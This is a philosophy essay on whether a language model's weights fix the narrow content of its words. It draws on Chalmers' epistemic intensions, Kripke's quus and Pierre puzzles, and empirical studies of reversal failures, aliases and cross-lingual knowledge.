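*Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (Chalmers and Jackson 2001) builds such a set from four parts. The first is P, all the truths of microphysics. P doesn't rule out angels, so the second part is T, the "that's all" truth that the world contains nothing more than the description implies. P and T don't specify a reader's own place in the world, so the third part is I, the truths about who she is and what time it is for her. The last part is Q, the truths about what it is like to be each conscious creature, which we may need to work out what is red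 or hot.

The reasoning from this base to "there is water in the pool" has two stages. The ideal reasoner first works out the shape, composition, behaviour and appearance of larger bodies of matter. Anyone who has the concept of water can then tell which of these bodies are water, even without a definition. Chalmers and Jackson think that if the lakes turned out to hold two different liquids in about equal amounts, we would say that there were two sorts of water, though few people would have put this in a definition beforehand.

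Since nobody could take in so many facts, Chalmers and Jackson imagine a "virtual world" machine. Its supercomputer stores the physical facts and does the calculations, and a virtual reality device lets the user have any creature's experiences. In his book, Chalmers calls a similar machine a Cosmoscope. A reasonably intelligent person could use it to find out who Jack the Ripper was. The machine only supplies facts from the base and calculates a priori, so if its user can discover something, the base plausibly implies it.

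The user might also be relying on things she already knew, in which case the conclusion would not be a priori. Donaldson's example of Aurel illustrates Chalmers' answer. Aurel has never been to Australia but knows from maps and pictures that Sydney has an opera house. He could suspend judgement about all this evidence, then suppose that it is correct and conclude that there is an opera house. He would then know that if the evidence is correct, Sydney has an opera house, and this knowledge would not depend on the evidence. Donaldson finds the argument powerful but wonders whether anyone could suspend judgement about all their evidence at once.

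A language model is less able to set aside what it has learned about the world. Training on text about Sydney changed the same weights that the model reasons with, and telling it to ignore what it learned doesn't change them back. We therefore can't easily tell which of its conclusions rely on what it learned about the world. Some may still be a priori. Children also learn to add from experience, but the justification for a sum needn't depend on that experience.

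### From what speakers say to what they should say

Carnap (1955) describes a more practical precursor to Chalmers' approach in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*. He imagines two linguists studying a German speaker called Karl. One translates "Pferd" as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Because there are no unicorns, Karl's responses to actual animals can't settle which translation is right. But a linguist can describe a horse-like animal with a horn on its forehead and ask Karl whether he would call it a "Pferd". This method doesn't require the speaker to be human, and Carnap held that the concept of intension applies even to a robot.

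On this approach, a speaker's intensions depend on how he is disposed to answer. But people are disposed to make mistakes, especially with long sums. Donaldson gives 87,467 + 12,883 = 100,530 as an example of a true sum that people might get wrong, but the correct answer is 100,350. Chalmers therefore appeals to how a speaker should respond. For a network, "should" might refer to the answer the model itself would give after further reasoning, the answer its concepts commit it to, or the answer an interpreter would reach on its behalf.

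### More time to think

Extra time does improve many answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related questions. Its strictest measure is how often a model would get a whole group right on four attempts at each question, sixteen correct answers in all. On this measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55.1% at low reasoning effort to 97.5% at high effort on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about images.

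More time helps most when a model's mistakes are occasional slips. If a model is right 90% of the time, the majority answer from three independent attempts is right 97.2% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right 35.2% of the time, and more attempts lower that figure further. A model with unlimited time could therefore settle on a wrong answer.

A model's final answer after reflection depends on its weights, but also on how long we let it reason, how the program picks tokens and how we combine conflicting answers. If we make the same choices for every duplicate, they all produce the same result, so content defined this way is narrow. But a real model's context window limits how long it can reason. A model with a larger window would be a different system, and it might behave quite differently on longer texts. A model's final answer also doesn't establish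 what the answer should have been.

### What its concepts commit it to

Chalmers' view is closer to the idea that having a concept commits a thinker to certain conclusions. A model that has the concept of addition is committed to the answer 100,350, whatever it prints. If it has our concept of water, it is committed to concluding that water is XYZ on the supposition that the lakes have always held XYZ. The weights would fix these commitments if they determined the model's concepts and if the standards of good reasoning were the same for every thinker.

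It is hard to say which concept a model has without already knowing its commitments. Chalmers suggests that each word has some core inferences, such as the one from "x is a vixen" to "x is a female fox". Donaldson objects that Chalmers gives no account of what makes an inference core, and notes Timothy Williamson's argument that someone could fully understand "vixen" without being disposed to accept even this inference. Training makes a model likely to connect vixens both with being female and with having bushy tails. We could try to find out which connection is core by describing a vixen that has lost its tail, which the model should still call a vixen, and a male fox, which it shouldn't. But we would only learn more about the model's dispositions, some of which may be mistakes.

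The prompt can also change the commitments that go with a word. In an example from Chalmers and Jackson, the astronomer Leverrier uses "Neptune" for whatever planet disturbs the orbit of Uranus. He can know a priori that if some planet does this, it is Neptune. His wife knows only that "Neptune" names something he is looking for, so she can't know this a priori. The same model could adopt either use from a conversation, and the weights alone don't determine which one it adopts.

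### Plus and quus

A puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein makes the trouble with dispositions much more general. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies it to language models. Suppose somebody has never added numbers as large as 57, and define a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

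The person answers 125 when asked for 68 plus 57. All her past sums fit both addition and quus, so a sceptic asks what fact about her made 125, and not 5, the correct answer given what she meant by "plus". As *Machines of Meaning* (2024) explains, if there is no such fact, the problem seems to spread to every word.

She could say that she was always disposed to answer 125. But her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to take in, and they are faulty, because she sometimes forgets to carry. For a network, we can make the first point exact. With V tokens in its vocabulary and room for L tokens in its context window, the number of possible inputs is

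V + V² + … + Vᴸ.

The set of inputs that fit in a model's context window is enormous but finite, so two functions that differ only on sums too long for the window fit everything the model could ever do equally well. If the model always fails to carry in certain long sums within the window, a function that gives the same answers fits its behaviour better than addition does. We can call those answers errors only if we assume that the model means addition.

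The same goes for "water". Let "water*" pick out whatever "water" picks out in scenarios whose descriptions fit in the context window, and nothing in any other scenario. Every verdict the model could give is consistent with both intensions. A description of a complete scenario would never fit in the window, so the model's verdicts can't by themselves give "water" the intension Chalmers has in mind.

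*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* concludes that a model based only on finite past uses can't capture what "plus" refers to. This seems hasty, since people also learn "plus" from finitely many uses. If some fact about people's minds answers Kripke's sceptic, a fact about a network might too. Suppose researchers found that a network added column by column and used the same mechanism for every carry. Addition would then be a much simpler account of the mechanism than quus, and a forgotten carry would look like a breakdown. Finding such a mechanism is probably the best prospect for an answer based on the weights.

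It still assumes that simple functions are better candidates for meanings than gerrymandered ones. A theory of content has to supply that assumption, just as David Lewis appealed to a preference for natural properties against Putnam's reinterpretations. An externalist could instead say that a forgotten carry is an error because training rewarded correct sums, or because mathematicians would reject the answer. The standard of correctness would then lie outside the weights, and a network that got identical weights from a random number generator might not count as making any errors.

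### Reasoning on the model's behalf

The remaining option is for an interpreter to examine the model, decide what it means by "water", and use a Cosmoscope to work out what follows. This method doesn't depend on the model's limited memory, and the interpreter can disregard the model's slips. However, interpreters may disagree. One who knows about the model's training might decide that the model's word "water" applies only to H2O in every scenario. To get a narrow content, we would have to show the interpreter only the weights, the code and the input.

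If every interpreter also had to follow the same principles, they would reach the same conclusions about every duplicate. The weights would then determine the content relative to those principles. This dependence on principles is not a problem if one set is correct for all thinkers, since any theory of content needs some principles. But if several sets are equally good, the weights don't determine which one to use.

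An interpreter might also make too many of the judgements. In Chalmers and Jackson's story, the machine calculates and the human recognises the water. A clever enough reader could use a dictionary's entry for "water" to give a sensible verdict about any scenario, but this wouldn't show that the dictionary had the concept. We should attribute the intension to the model only if the model makes a good share of the judgements itself.

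### Putting scenarios to a model

We can adapt Carnap's method to find out how many of these judgements a model makes. The following questions would test whether it gives the verdicts that Chalmers' account predicts for "water" if Kripke and Putnam are right about counterfactual cases.

| Question | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| Suppose chemists were mistaken, and the liquid in our lakes and taps has always been XYZ. Is water XYZ? | Yes |
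| The liquid in our lakes is H2O. If it had been XYZ instead, would water have been XYZ? | No |
| Suppose our lakes have always held XYZ, but one swimming pool holds H2O. Is there water in that pool? | No |
| Suppose about half our lakes have always held H2O and the rest XYZ, and nobody noticed any difference. Is XYZ a sort of water? | Yes |

An experimenter could write four versions of each question, put "yes" and "no" in both orders, and run each combination six times, each time in a new conversation. That would give 4 × 4 × 2 × 6 = 192 answers. Some versions should reverse the question, for instance by asking whether water is something other than XYZ, so that a model can't pass just by tending to say yes.

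The descriptions must not use the word under test or a near-synonym. Donaldson gives the example of a speaker who has reasonable but misleading evidence that woodchucks and groundhogs are different species, although they are the same. If we tell her that a field contains three woodchucks, she will say that it contains three woodchucks, but if we call the same animals groundhogs, she will say that it contains no woodchucks. We therefore learn what she means by "woodchuck" only if we describe the animals in other terms.

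No published study seems to have presented language models with Twin Earth cases, or with Kripke's case about the logician Kurt Gödel, in this way. The nearest is probably *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), which concerns scientific realism. It notes that models' outputs largely reflect the views in their training text. An experimenter should therefore use invented substances as well as XYZ.

In Kripke's imagined Gödel case, a man called Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic and his friend Gödel stole the proof. Kripke judged that "Gödel" would still refer to the thief. Chalmers and Jackson count this judgment as armchair reasoning about a scenario, which their account requires. In 2004 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz posted two versions of a similar story, followed by questions such as who murdered Gödel. A reader's answer shows which man they take the name to refer to, and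 they don't have to give a theory of reference. Indirect questions like this would also suit a model, ideally with invented names.

### How consistent would the verdicts be?

Kelly and colleagues found that the five best models they tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when all sixteen answers in a group had to be right. On groups without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development.

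The errors were concentrated in certain questions. Gemini 4 Neon was right 96.8% of the time. If its errors had been spread randomly across its answers, it would have got all 16 answers in a group right about 59% of the time (0.968¹⁶), but it did so 85.8% of the time. The errors were much less concentrated in certain groups. Among the twelve best models, most groups with any errors had them on only one question. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few errors.

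This matters because an epistemic intension is a function from scenarios, while a model responds to descriptions. If a model gives the expected verdict about XYZ in three wordings of a scenario and the opposite verdict in a fourth, the natural conclusion is that it has the concept and the fourth wording causes an error. If its answers stay evenly split, there may be no fact about what its concept picks out in that scenario. Similarly, in Carnap's example of a human speaker, Karl may have no settled view on whether "Mensch" (human being) applies to a creature halfway between a man and a dog, because he has never needed one.

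Kelly and colleagues also found that in about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. A model trained on discussions of Twin Earth might make this mistake with the half-and-half lakes and answer that only H2O is water, because that is the usual verdict about the standard Twin Earth case.

### An intension without the a priori

Some philosophers, following W. V. Quine, doubt that anything is a priori. Chalmers offers them a fallback called a Ramsey intension. To evaluate it, a thinker provisionally accepts that a scenario is actual and asks what it would be rational to conclude. This is how people usually judge indicative conditionals such as "if the lakes hold XYZ, then water is XYZ". The conclusion need not be justified independently of experience. Chalmers thinks Ramsey intensions are very similar to epistemic intensions,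 though arguably not always the same, and he regards the a priori version as more fundamental.

Ramsey intensions suit language models better because a model can't set aside its training. The questions about XYZ come close to testing these intensions directly. But Ramsey intensions still depend on what it is rational to conclude, so the problem of idealisation remains. We could drop the rationality requirement and record the model's actual verdicts. Duplicates under the same conditions would share the resulting function, but a model could then never be wrong about what follows from a supposition. It seems better to treat the verdicts as evidence about the model's content, since an occasional bad answer needn't change that content.

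### Are models rational enough to think?

If models don't think at all, they have no thoughts for any of these intensions to belong to. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue for this as follows:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence.
2. Thinkers are by their nature rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

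The argument is valid, but its force depends on how rational a thinker has to be. If a single failure to respond correctly to evidence makes something irrational, then today's models are irrational, since a model that overlooks a changed detail in a puzzle is ignoring evidence. But people are irrational by that standard too. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the study kept only questions that at least three out of four people could solve. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four people named a real treaty.

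If thinkers need only respond correctly most of the time, the first premise is hard to defend for the best models of 2026. They answer nearly all of these questions correctly, and Kelly and colleagues point out that AI has also contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A defender could reply that a correct answer is not a response to evidence if the model reached it only because certain words tend to go together. It is fair to require more than word association, and we can test for it by changing only the relevant fact in a prompt and checking whether the answer changes as it should. The model would have to pass on unfamiliar cases, for which it has no stock answer.

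In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) also reject the argument, but they suggest that if models think, they probably do so only by association, as someone might think of pepper on hearing "salt". Such thinking is neither rational nor irrational. If they are right, a model could have thoughts without having epistemic intensions, because it would have no reasoning for us to idealise.

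The large gains from extra reasoning on mathematical questions count somewhat against this view, though a long enough chain of associations might produce them too. Kelly and colleagues also report 132 cases in which a model made a mistake in a simple text procedure, mostly among the smallest models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. If a small model did this with the question about XYZ, we would have to decide whether the steps or the final answer expressed its verdict.

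## Two names for one thing: Frege cases in people and language models

People can contradict themselves without reasoning badly. In Saul Kripke's 1979 example, a Frenchman called Pierre hears in France that London is pretty and comes to believe it, saying "Londres est jolie". He later moves to London, learns English from the people around him rather than by translation, and finds the city ugly. He now says "London is not pretty", but he still believes what he heard in France because he doesn't know that Londres and London are the same city.

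The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the case as an argument for narrow content. The broad contents of Pierre's beliefs contradict each other, since one is that a certain city is pretty and the other is that the same city is not. But Pierre is not irrational, because he could not discover the contradiction however carefully he reasoned. So the content that matters when we judge whether someone is rational does not seem to be broad. (Kripke himself offered no solution and did not discuss narrow content.)

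The example doesn't fully support this conclusion. Pierre's case shows that the content of his beliefs must specify more than a city, but this finer-grained content could still depend on his surroundings, as Stalnaker thinks. To argue that it doesn't, we can imagine a duplicate of Pierre on a planet where "Londres" and "London" name two different cities. The duplicate has gone through the same reasoning as Pierre, but his beliefs don't conflict. If the two men are equally rational, whatever makes their beliefs reasonable must be something they share. It might not be content, though. Fodor, who dismissed such cases as accidents, thought that the two mental symbols involved differed only in form.

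### Modes of presentation

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* recounts that Frege described the sense of a name as "the mode of presentation" and thought that anyone familiar enough with the language could grasp it. A shared sense doesn't explain Pierre's case, because he would have his own two ways of thinking about London even if all Londoners attached the same sense to "London". Philosophers now often use "mode of presentation" for the way a particular thinker thinks of a thing.

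Stephen Schiffer called one condition on modes of presentation "Frege's constraint". Roughly, if someone both accepts and rejects the same claim about a thing without being irrational, she must be thinking of the thing under two modes of presentation. The constraint leaves open what a mode of presentation is.

Chalmers proposes that narrow content is an epistemic intension, which gives a concept's extension in each scenario considered as actual. Pierre's concept of Londres picks out, roughly, the famous city called "Londres" that the person at the centre has heard about. His concept of London picks out the grimy city where that person has been living. These are different cities in a scenario where Londres is a beautiful city far away, perhaps in India, and the person at the centre lives in an ugly city called "London". Pierre's beliefs that Londres is pretty and that London is not are both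 true in that scenario, so they are compatible. Chalmers remarks that if Pierre lived in such a world, he would be right about everything and rarely surprised.

This proposal satisfies Frege's constraint. If two concepts, A and B, have the same epistemic intension, "A is B" is true in every scenario, so an ideal reasoner could know it a priori. Anyone who believed that A is pretty and B is not could then discover the contradiction just by thinking. So if somebody holds both beliefs without any mistake in reasoning, A and B must have different epistemic intensions.

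The proposal also explains how "Pierre believes that London is pretty" and "Pierre believes that London is not pretty" can both be true. For Chalmers, each report requires a belief about London under a suitable epistemic intension, and both of Pierre's intensions are suitable. Other reports are stricter about which intensions are suitable. If Ralph has noticed only that the man in the cape is muscular, then "Ralph believes that Clark Kent is muscular" is false, even though Clark Kent is that man. Chalmers admits that what counts as suitable is vague and may vary with context.

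Because the account appeals to ideal reasoning, epistemic intensions explain a failure to connect two names when the thinker lacks information, as Pierre does, but not when the thinker simply hasn't done the reasoning. For example, 7 × 13 and the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 13 are both 91, which anyone could work out a priori. Someone who had done neither calculation might bet on the first number in a raffle and against the second. She seems to be thinking of one number in two ways, but her two concepts have the same epistemic intension. Chalmers accepts that, on his account, a complex proof is as trivial as the simplest inference. He notes that subjunctive content does no better, and thinks a more fine-grained kind of epistemic content could handle these cases.

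### What would count as a Frege case in a model?

The actor Cary Grant was born Archie Leach. Suppose a model can tell us that Cary Grant starred in *North by Northwest* and that Archie Leach was born in Bristol, but denies that Cary Grant was born in Bristol. This could be a Frege case, and three criteria would help us decide:

1. The model knows facts under each name.
2. It fails to combine them, so it doesn't apply to one name what it knows under the other.
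3. It corrects itself when someone tells it that the names corefer, meaning that they pick out the same thing.

The first criterion rules out ignorance. If the model had never learned where Archie Leach was born, it would have nothing to combine. The third helps rule out failed retrieval, in which the model has learned that Grant is Leach but doesn't use this when it answers. A model with that problem should often accept the identity if we ask about it directly, and should sometimes get the birthplace right if we repeat or reword the question. In a Frege case, repeating the question shouldn't help, but supplying the identity should. A useful control is to mention Archie Leach without saying who he was. If that restores the right answer, the model had probably already learned the identity.

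### Aliases and edited facts

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on 14,672 facts, asking about the same fact each time and changing only the name in the question. They took the alternative names from Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article on *The New York Times*. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, correctly answered that David Guetta was a DJ, but it answered "actor" when asked about Jack Back, a pseudonym of Guetta's.

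In a pilot, the same model answered one question correctly and the other incorrectly in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. It was right only with the usual name in about 2,800 of these pairs, and only with the alternative name in 608. In the main experiment, the models handled differences in spelling better than aliases and abbreviations. Larger models were generally, but not always, more consistent.

These are not yet Frege cases, because Pythia may have learned nothing about Jack Back and guessed. The researchers did not test what else it had learned under that name, or tell it that Back was Guetta. They did ask it directly whether pairs of names referred to the same subject. It accepted only 33.4% of the true pairs and rejected 71.1% of the false ones, for an average accuracy of 52.2%, barely better than chance. So it either had not learned most of the identities or could not report them. Yet it did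 not store facts entirely separately for each name. When questions used the usual name, accuracy rose with the number of times the training text mentioned the subject under any name. Once the researchers controlled for this total, the frequency of the usual name made almost no difference.

Another approach is to edit a fact under one name and see whether the change reaches another. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of changing who a model takes the musician Prince's sibling to be. The model should then give the new answer about Prince Roger Nelson, and also about the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince again. *SUIT* (2025) compares three editing methods on 100 edits of this general kind:

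| Editing method | New answer under an alias | New answer under a description | Unrelated facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 0% | 59.7% |
| SUIT | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| MEMIT | 13.1% | 0% | 22.0% |

After edits with AlphaEdit and SUIT, the model always gave the new fact for the alias too, which suggests that the network processes both names partly in the same way. This could be because an alias repeats part of the usual name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" does, rather than because the network treats the two as names of one man. The failures with descriptions are hard to interpret, because the model first has to work out who founded the label and may fail at that step. MEMIT's low score for aliases is weak evidence that the network processes the names separately, since this method also changed most of the unrelated facts and may have damaged the model more generally.

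### Facts that work in only one direction

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, a failure that looks like a Frege case. They trained models on statements about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'". A model trained on sentences that always put her name before the title could produce the title when given her name, but not her name when given the title.

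The problem persists when models are trained in the ordinary way, by predicting the next token. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on most facts in both directions, so that they could learn that the relations were reversible, and on a few facts in one direction only. Models trained in the ordinary way answered almost none of the reversed questions about those few facts correctly. Training that hid parts of a sentence and made the model fill them in worked better. On the invented celebrities, accuracy reached 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B and 86.4% for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions at once. But accuracy fell to zero if the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for.

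Coda-Forno and colleagues also found that the activations for each fact and its reverse were far apart. A simple probe could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. The models therefore seem to have stored a fact and its reverse as separate entries, although the probe could have missed a more complicated link between them.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) explains the reversal curse with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the part of a weight matrix that would have to store the reverse facts stays at zero when a model is trained in one direction. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes reversal failures to the left-to-right order of training, and finds that models do understand inverse relations.

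The reversal curse is therefore better described as failed retrieval. The training text stated that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey through Time", and the model doesn't have one set of facts about Barrington and another about the director. Many examples of the curse don't even involve two names for one thing. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that "A is B" is only shorthand for a relation that has an inverse. But the curse can easily produce a false positive in a test for Frege cases. A model that learned that Cary Grant was born Archie Leach only from sentences in that order might fail a question that starts with "Archie Leach" just because of the curse.

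### Pierre's case in two languages

Models sometimes know a fact in one language but not in another, which is closer to Pierre's situation. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, and translated each into the other 11. For example, a model may know from German text that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt, but be unable to say so in another language. When the best models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, answered a question correctly in the original language, they also got it right in another language about two-thirds of the time.

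The researchers then gave hints to a smaller model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its score rose from 62.3% without a hint to 70.0% when the prompt named the original language, and to 75.8% when the prompt also included the article's title in that language. Giving the title is a little like telling Pierre that London is Londres. But more than half of the improvement came from naming the language, which looks more like help with retrieval, since it doesn't identify any two names as coreferring. With the article's text in the prompt, the model scored 96.0%, so it had little trouble understanding the languages.

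Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, give a stronger reason to suspect failed retrieval. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each question ten times. One question was when Kreeda Bharti was established. A Hindi source gives the year as 1992. If the models could use this fact only in Hindi, their answers in other languages should have been wild guesses. Instead, the answers were scattered around the Hindi one. The researchers estimate that combining repeated attempts makes the answers in the two languages match in 90–95% of examples. The remaining 5–10% are the best place to look for Frege cases, though errors in the test data may explain some of them.

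Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, controlled what small models learned in each language. They taught the models facts about invented people in English and then asked about those people in other languages. Accuracy ranged from about 8% for one model in Japanese to 47% for another in French. They chose Polish names because other languages often leave such names unchanged. The models therefore often failed even when both languages used the same name, and Pierre's confusion over two names can't explain those failures.

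Names do differ between English and Persian, which use different scripts. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a small model trained on English and trained it further on Persian text, after removing every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects they planned to ask about. They then tested it on questions with five answer options. A little knowledge carried over. Of the facts the model got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian, compared with 27.5% for a model with no Persian training.

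The researchers then replaced the removed sentences with neutral ones that contained the Persian names but none of the facts. This lowered the score to 35.6%. They suggest that the model may have formed a shallow, Persian-only representation of each subject, which weakened what it had learned in English. If so, the model resembles Pierre, who formed a second idea of London by living there and did not link it to his first. But they also suggest that the repetitive sentences may simply have made the model worse. They did not test whether it would recover if told which names refer to the same subject.

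Question wording and model size also complicate these results. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a prompt's fluency matters more than which version of a name it uses. The models in the two controlled experiments were far smaller than the best models of late 2026, but greater size may not be enough. Goldman and colleagues found that, in one family of models, the share of facts that carried over to other languages rose only slightly beyond 14 billion weights.

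None of these experiments applies all three criteria to the same pair of names. A better test would train a model on several facts about an invented woman, Ilse Varga, including that she was born in Győr, and several about an invented painter, Corvina. The experimenter would ask where Corvina was born, then tell the model that Corvina is Varga and ask again. The first time, the model should answer that it doesn't know, which would be as reasonable as Pierre's opinions about London. The experimenter would also teach and test other facts under a single name, to measure how often the model fails to retrieve what it has learned.

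### Does a different vector mean a different content?

Researchers can also check whether two names produce similar activations. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well the activations for mentions of the same person, place or organisation clustered. When the mentions used different names, five older models scored between 0.66 and 0.8, where 1 means perfect clusters.

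The scores fell when the names looked very different. Llama 2 7B scored only 0.5 on names as different as Saski Baskonia and Taugrés, which refer to the same basketball team. Across all the varied names, this model's score rose from 0.3 before the first layer to 0.81 by the eighth, so the grouping depends heavily on how the network uses the surrounding words. But sentences about one team tend to mention the same players and league, so their activations could be similar even if the network had not connected the team's two names.

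Two names can produce different activations without differing in content. A row of activations is a vehicle, which carries content as ink on a page does. "Cat" and "CAT" can be different tokens with different activations, but they don't present the animal in two ways. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes a more surprising case, in which researchers took activations from a model trained only on English, rotated them, and put them into a model trained only on German. In 85% of pairs, this moved the German model's answer towards the capital that went with the inserted activations. The German model's own activations had this effect 98% of the time, and random numbers about 50%. So two quite different rows of numbers can have much the same effect on a model's answer.

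Conversely, a model may have two modes of presentation even if it always combines what it knows under two names. Chalmers points out that even someone who knows that Cary Grant is Archie Leach might treat the two names differently after hearing that they belonged to different men. We could test a model by telling it that Archie Leach died as a boy, and that the film star called Cary Grant was somebody else who had borrowed his life story. If the model then assigns *North by Northwest* to Grant and the birth in Bristol to Leach, and does the same with other facts and other wordings, we have evidence that its two concepts differ in epistemic intension, however similar their activations are. If it can't separate the facts at all, it may have a single concept with two names.

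## Objections to epistemic intensions as internal content

If a model could distinguish Cary Grant from Archie Leach when asked, we would have some reason to attribute two epistemic intensions to it. Critics doubt that these intensions are well defined for anyone, and some doubt that they are narrow.

### A vocabulary for describing scenarios

Chalmers' definition requires a complete description of each scenario in neutral terms, which exclude words like "water". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Laura Schroeter, Scott Soames and Sarah Sawyer among the philosophers who question whether any language could provide such descriptions. Schroeter argues in *The rationalist foundations of Chalmers's 2-d semantics* (2004) that the language would also have to give thinkers accurate a priori access to what is possible. Anyone who doubts that we can learn what is possible by reasoning alone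 will therefore doubt that such a language exists.

Neutral terms are also hard to recognise. We test a word by trying to think of a Twin Earth story for it, so a word may seem neutral only because nobody has thought of a good one yet. Burge found stories for "sofa" and "contract", which are not words for natural kinds.

For people, words for experiences are among the better candidates. If Oscar and his double have the same sensation when they look at a ripe tomato, each can think of it as "this kind of sensation" and mean the same kind. A network trained only on text can't do this. Suppose that on another planet everyone's sensations of red and green are swapped, so that tomatoes look to people there the way grass looks to us. They still call tomatoes "red" and write the same text as we do, so engineers there could train a network with the same weights as one of ours. If each network's words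 get their meanings from the people who wrote its training text, a description that mentions the sensation of red expresses a different hypothesis for each network.

The words of physics are not much safer. We could replace "charge" with a description of what charge does, but that description would mention attraction and distance, which we would also have to replace. We would probably be left with only logic, mathematics and perhaps "cause". A description in those terms gives only a structure, so it is open to Putnam's reinterpretations.

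A network and its duplicates receive the same tokens, so a term for a pattern of tokens could be neutral. The network might then think of elms as whatever usually causes the token "elm" to appear. But the usual causes of that token include typists and keyboards as well as trees. A model with a camera is better placed, because it could also think of elms as whatever causes images of a certain kind.

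One response is to do without a fully neutral language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Two-Dimensional Semantics*, Jackson's version of the framework is a tool for testing how someone currently relates one vocabulary to another. Researchers could take a model's words "bark", "leaf" and "seed" for granted and find out how its use of "elm" depends on them. This would be enough for most practical purposes, since the people who use the model mean the same by "bark" as the people who wrote its training text. But it would not show that the weights fix the meaning of "elm", because "bark" might still have a broad meaning. The objection is therefore more serious for a text-only network than for a person.

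### What speakers know about names

Even with a perfect vocabulary, a thinker would still need to tell which person in a scenario a name refers to. Soames objects that speakers may have no a priori knowledge of what determines this. Most people who use the name "Aristotle" couldn't say what makes it the name of one ancient Greek rather than another, and philosophers of language disagree about the answer.

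Ball, in *Two-Dimensionalism and the Social Character of Meaning*, thinks that Soames and several other critics attack a view Chalmers doesn't hold, namely that a name means a description speakers associate with it. Chalmers' intensions depend instead on a speaker's judgements about cases. This reply works equally well for a model, since we can ask it about cases even if it explains its own concepts badly.

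Speaks (2009), in *Epistemic two-dimensionalism*, presents an objection that doesn't depend on descriptions giving the meanings of names. Suppose that a fan's beliefs about Mick Jagger fall into two groups of equal importance. Let F be the property of having sung lead on "Sympathy for the Devil", enrolled at the London School of Economics and starred in the film *Freejack*. Let G be the property of being one of the Glimmer Twins, having been born in Kent in 1943 and having helped to organise the concert at Altamont. In some scenarios, one man has F and a different man has G. Nothing favours either man, so "Mick Jagger" picks out nobody in those scenarios. The following is then true in every scenario:

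if Mick Jagger exists, then it is not the case that one man has F and another has G.

On Chalmers' account, the fan could know this a priori. But it seems clear that the fan couldn't rule out, just by thinking, that Jagger has F and somebody else has G. In *Epistemic Two-Dimensionalism and the Epistemic Argument*, Speaks (2010) makes the general point with the basketball player Larry Bird. If we know that Bird was born in Indiana, we can't work out a priori whether anyone is seven feet tall.

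A defender might say that if we learned that one man had F and another had G, we would refuse to call either of them Mick Jagger. Speaks answers that this concerns only how we would judge a description that contains no names. Someone who already knows that Jagger has F starts from different information, and what they could deduce from it is a separate question.

Chalmers could also reply that a scenario includes the history of the name. If the people who taught the fan the name were talking about the man with F, then he is Jagger, whatever the other man did. To make the two men equally good candidates again, Speaks would have to suppose that half of those people were talking about one man and half about the other. The conditional would then be that if Mick Jagger exists, the fan's use of his name doesn't come equally from two different men. That is more plausibly knowable a priori, though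 not obviously so.

Balanced cases could easily arise in a network. A model might learn from articles about two chemists with the same name and treat them as one person. If we then prompted it to suppose that they were two people, it might have no stable disposition to apply the name to one rather than the other. Its duplicates would also lack such a disposition, so the objection gives us no reason to think that the intension is broad. The objection does threaten the link between a sentence's having an intension that is true in every scenario and its being knowable a priori.

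Ball's own objection targets the same link. Burge's patient gave up a belief about arthritis because his doctor corrected him. Ball describes a thinker who would be willing to give up any belief in response to evidence, especially what experts tell her. According to Ball, she could be very much like us, but nothing would be a priori for her by Chalmers' standards. She could still find it trivial that Hesperus is Hesperus and informative that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Chalmers explains this difference by saying that only the first thought is true in every scenario, and so a priori, but neither thought would be a priori for her.

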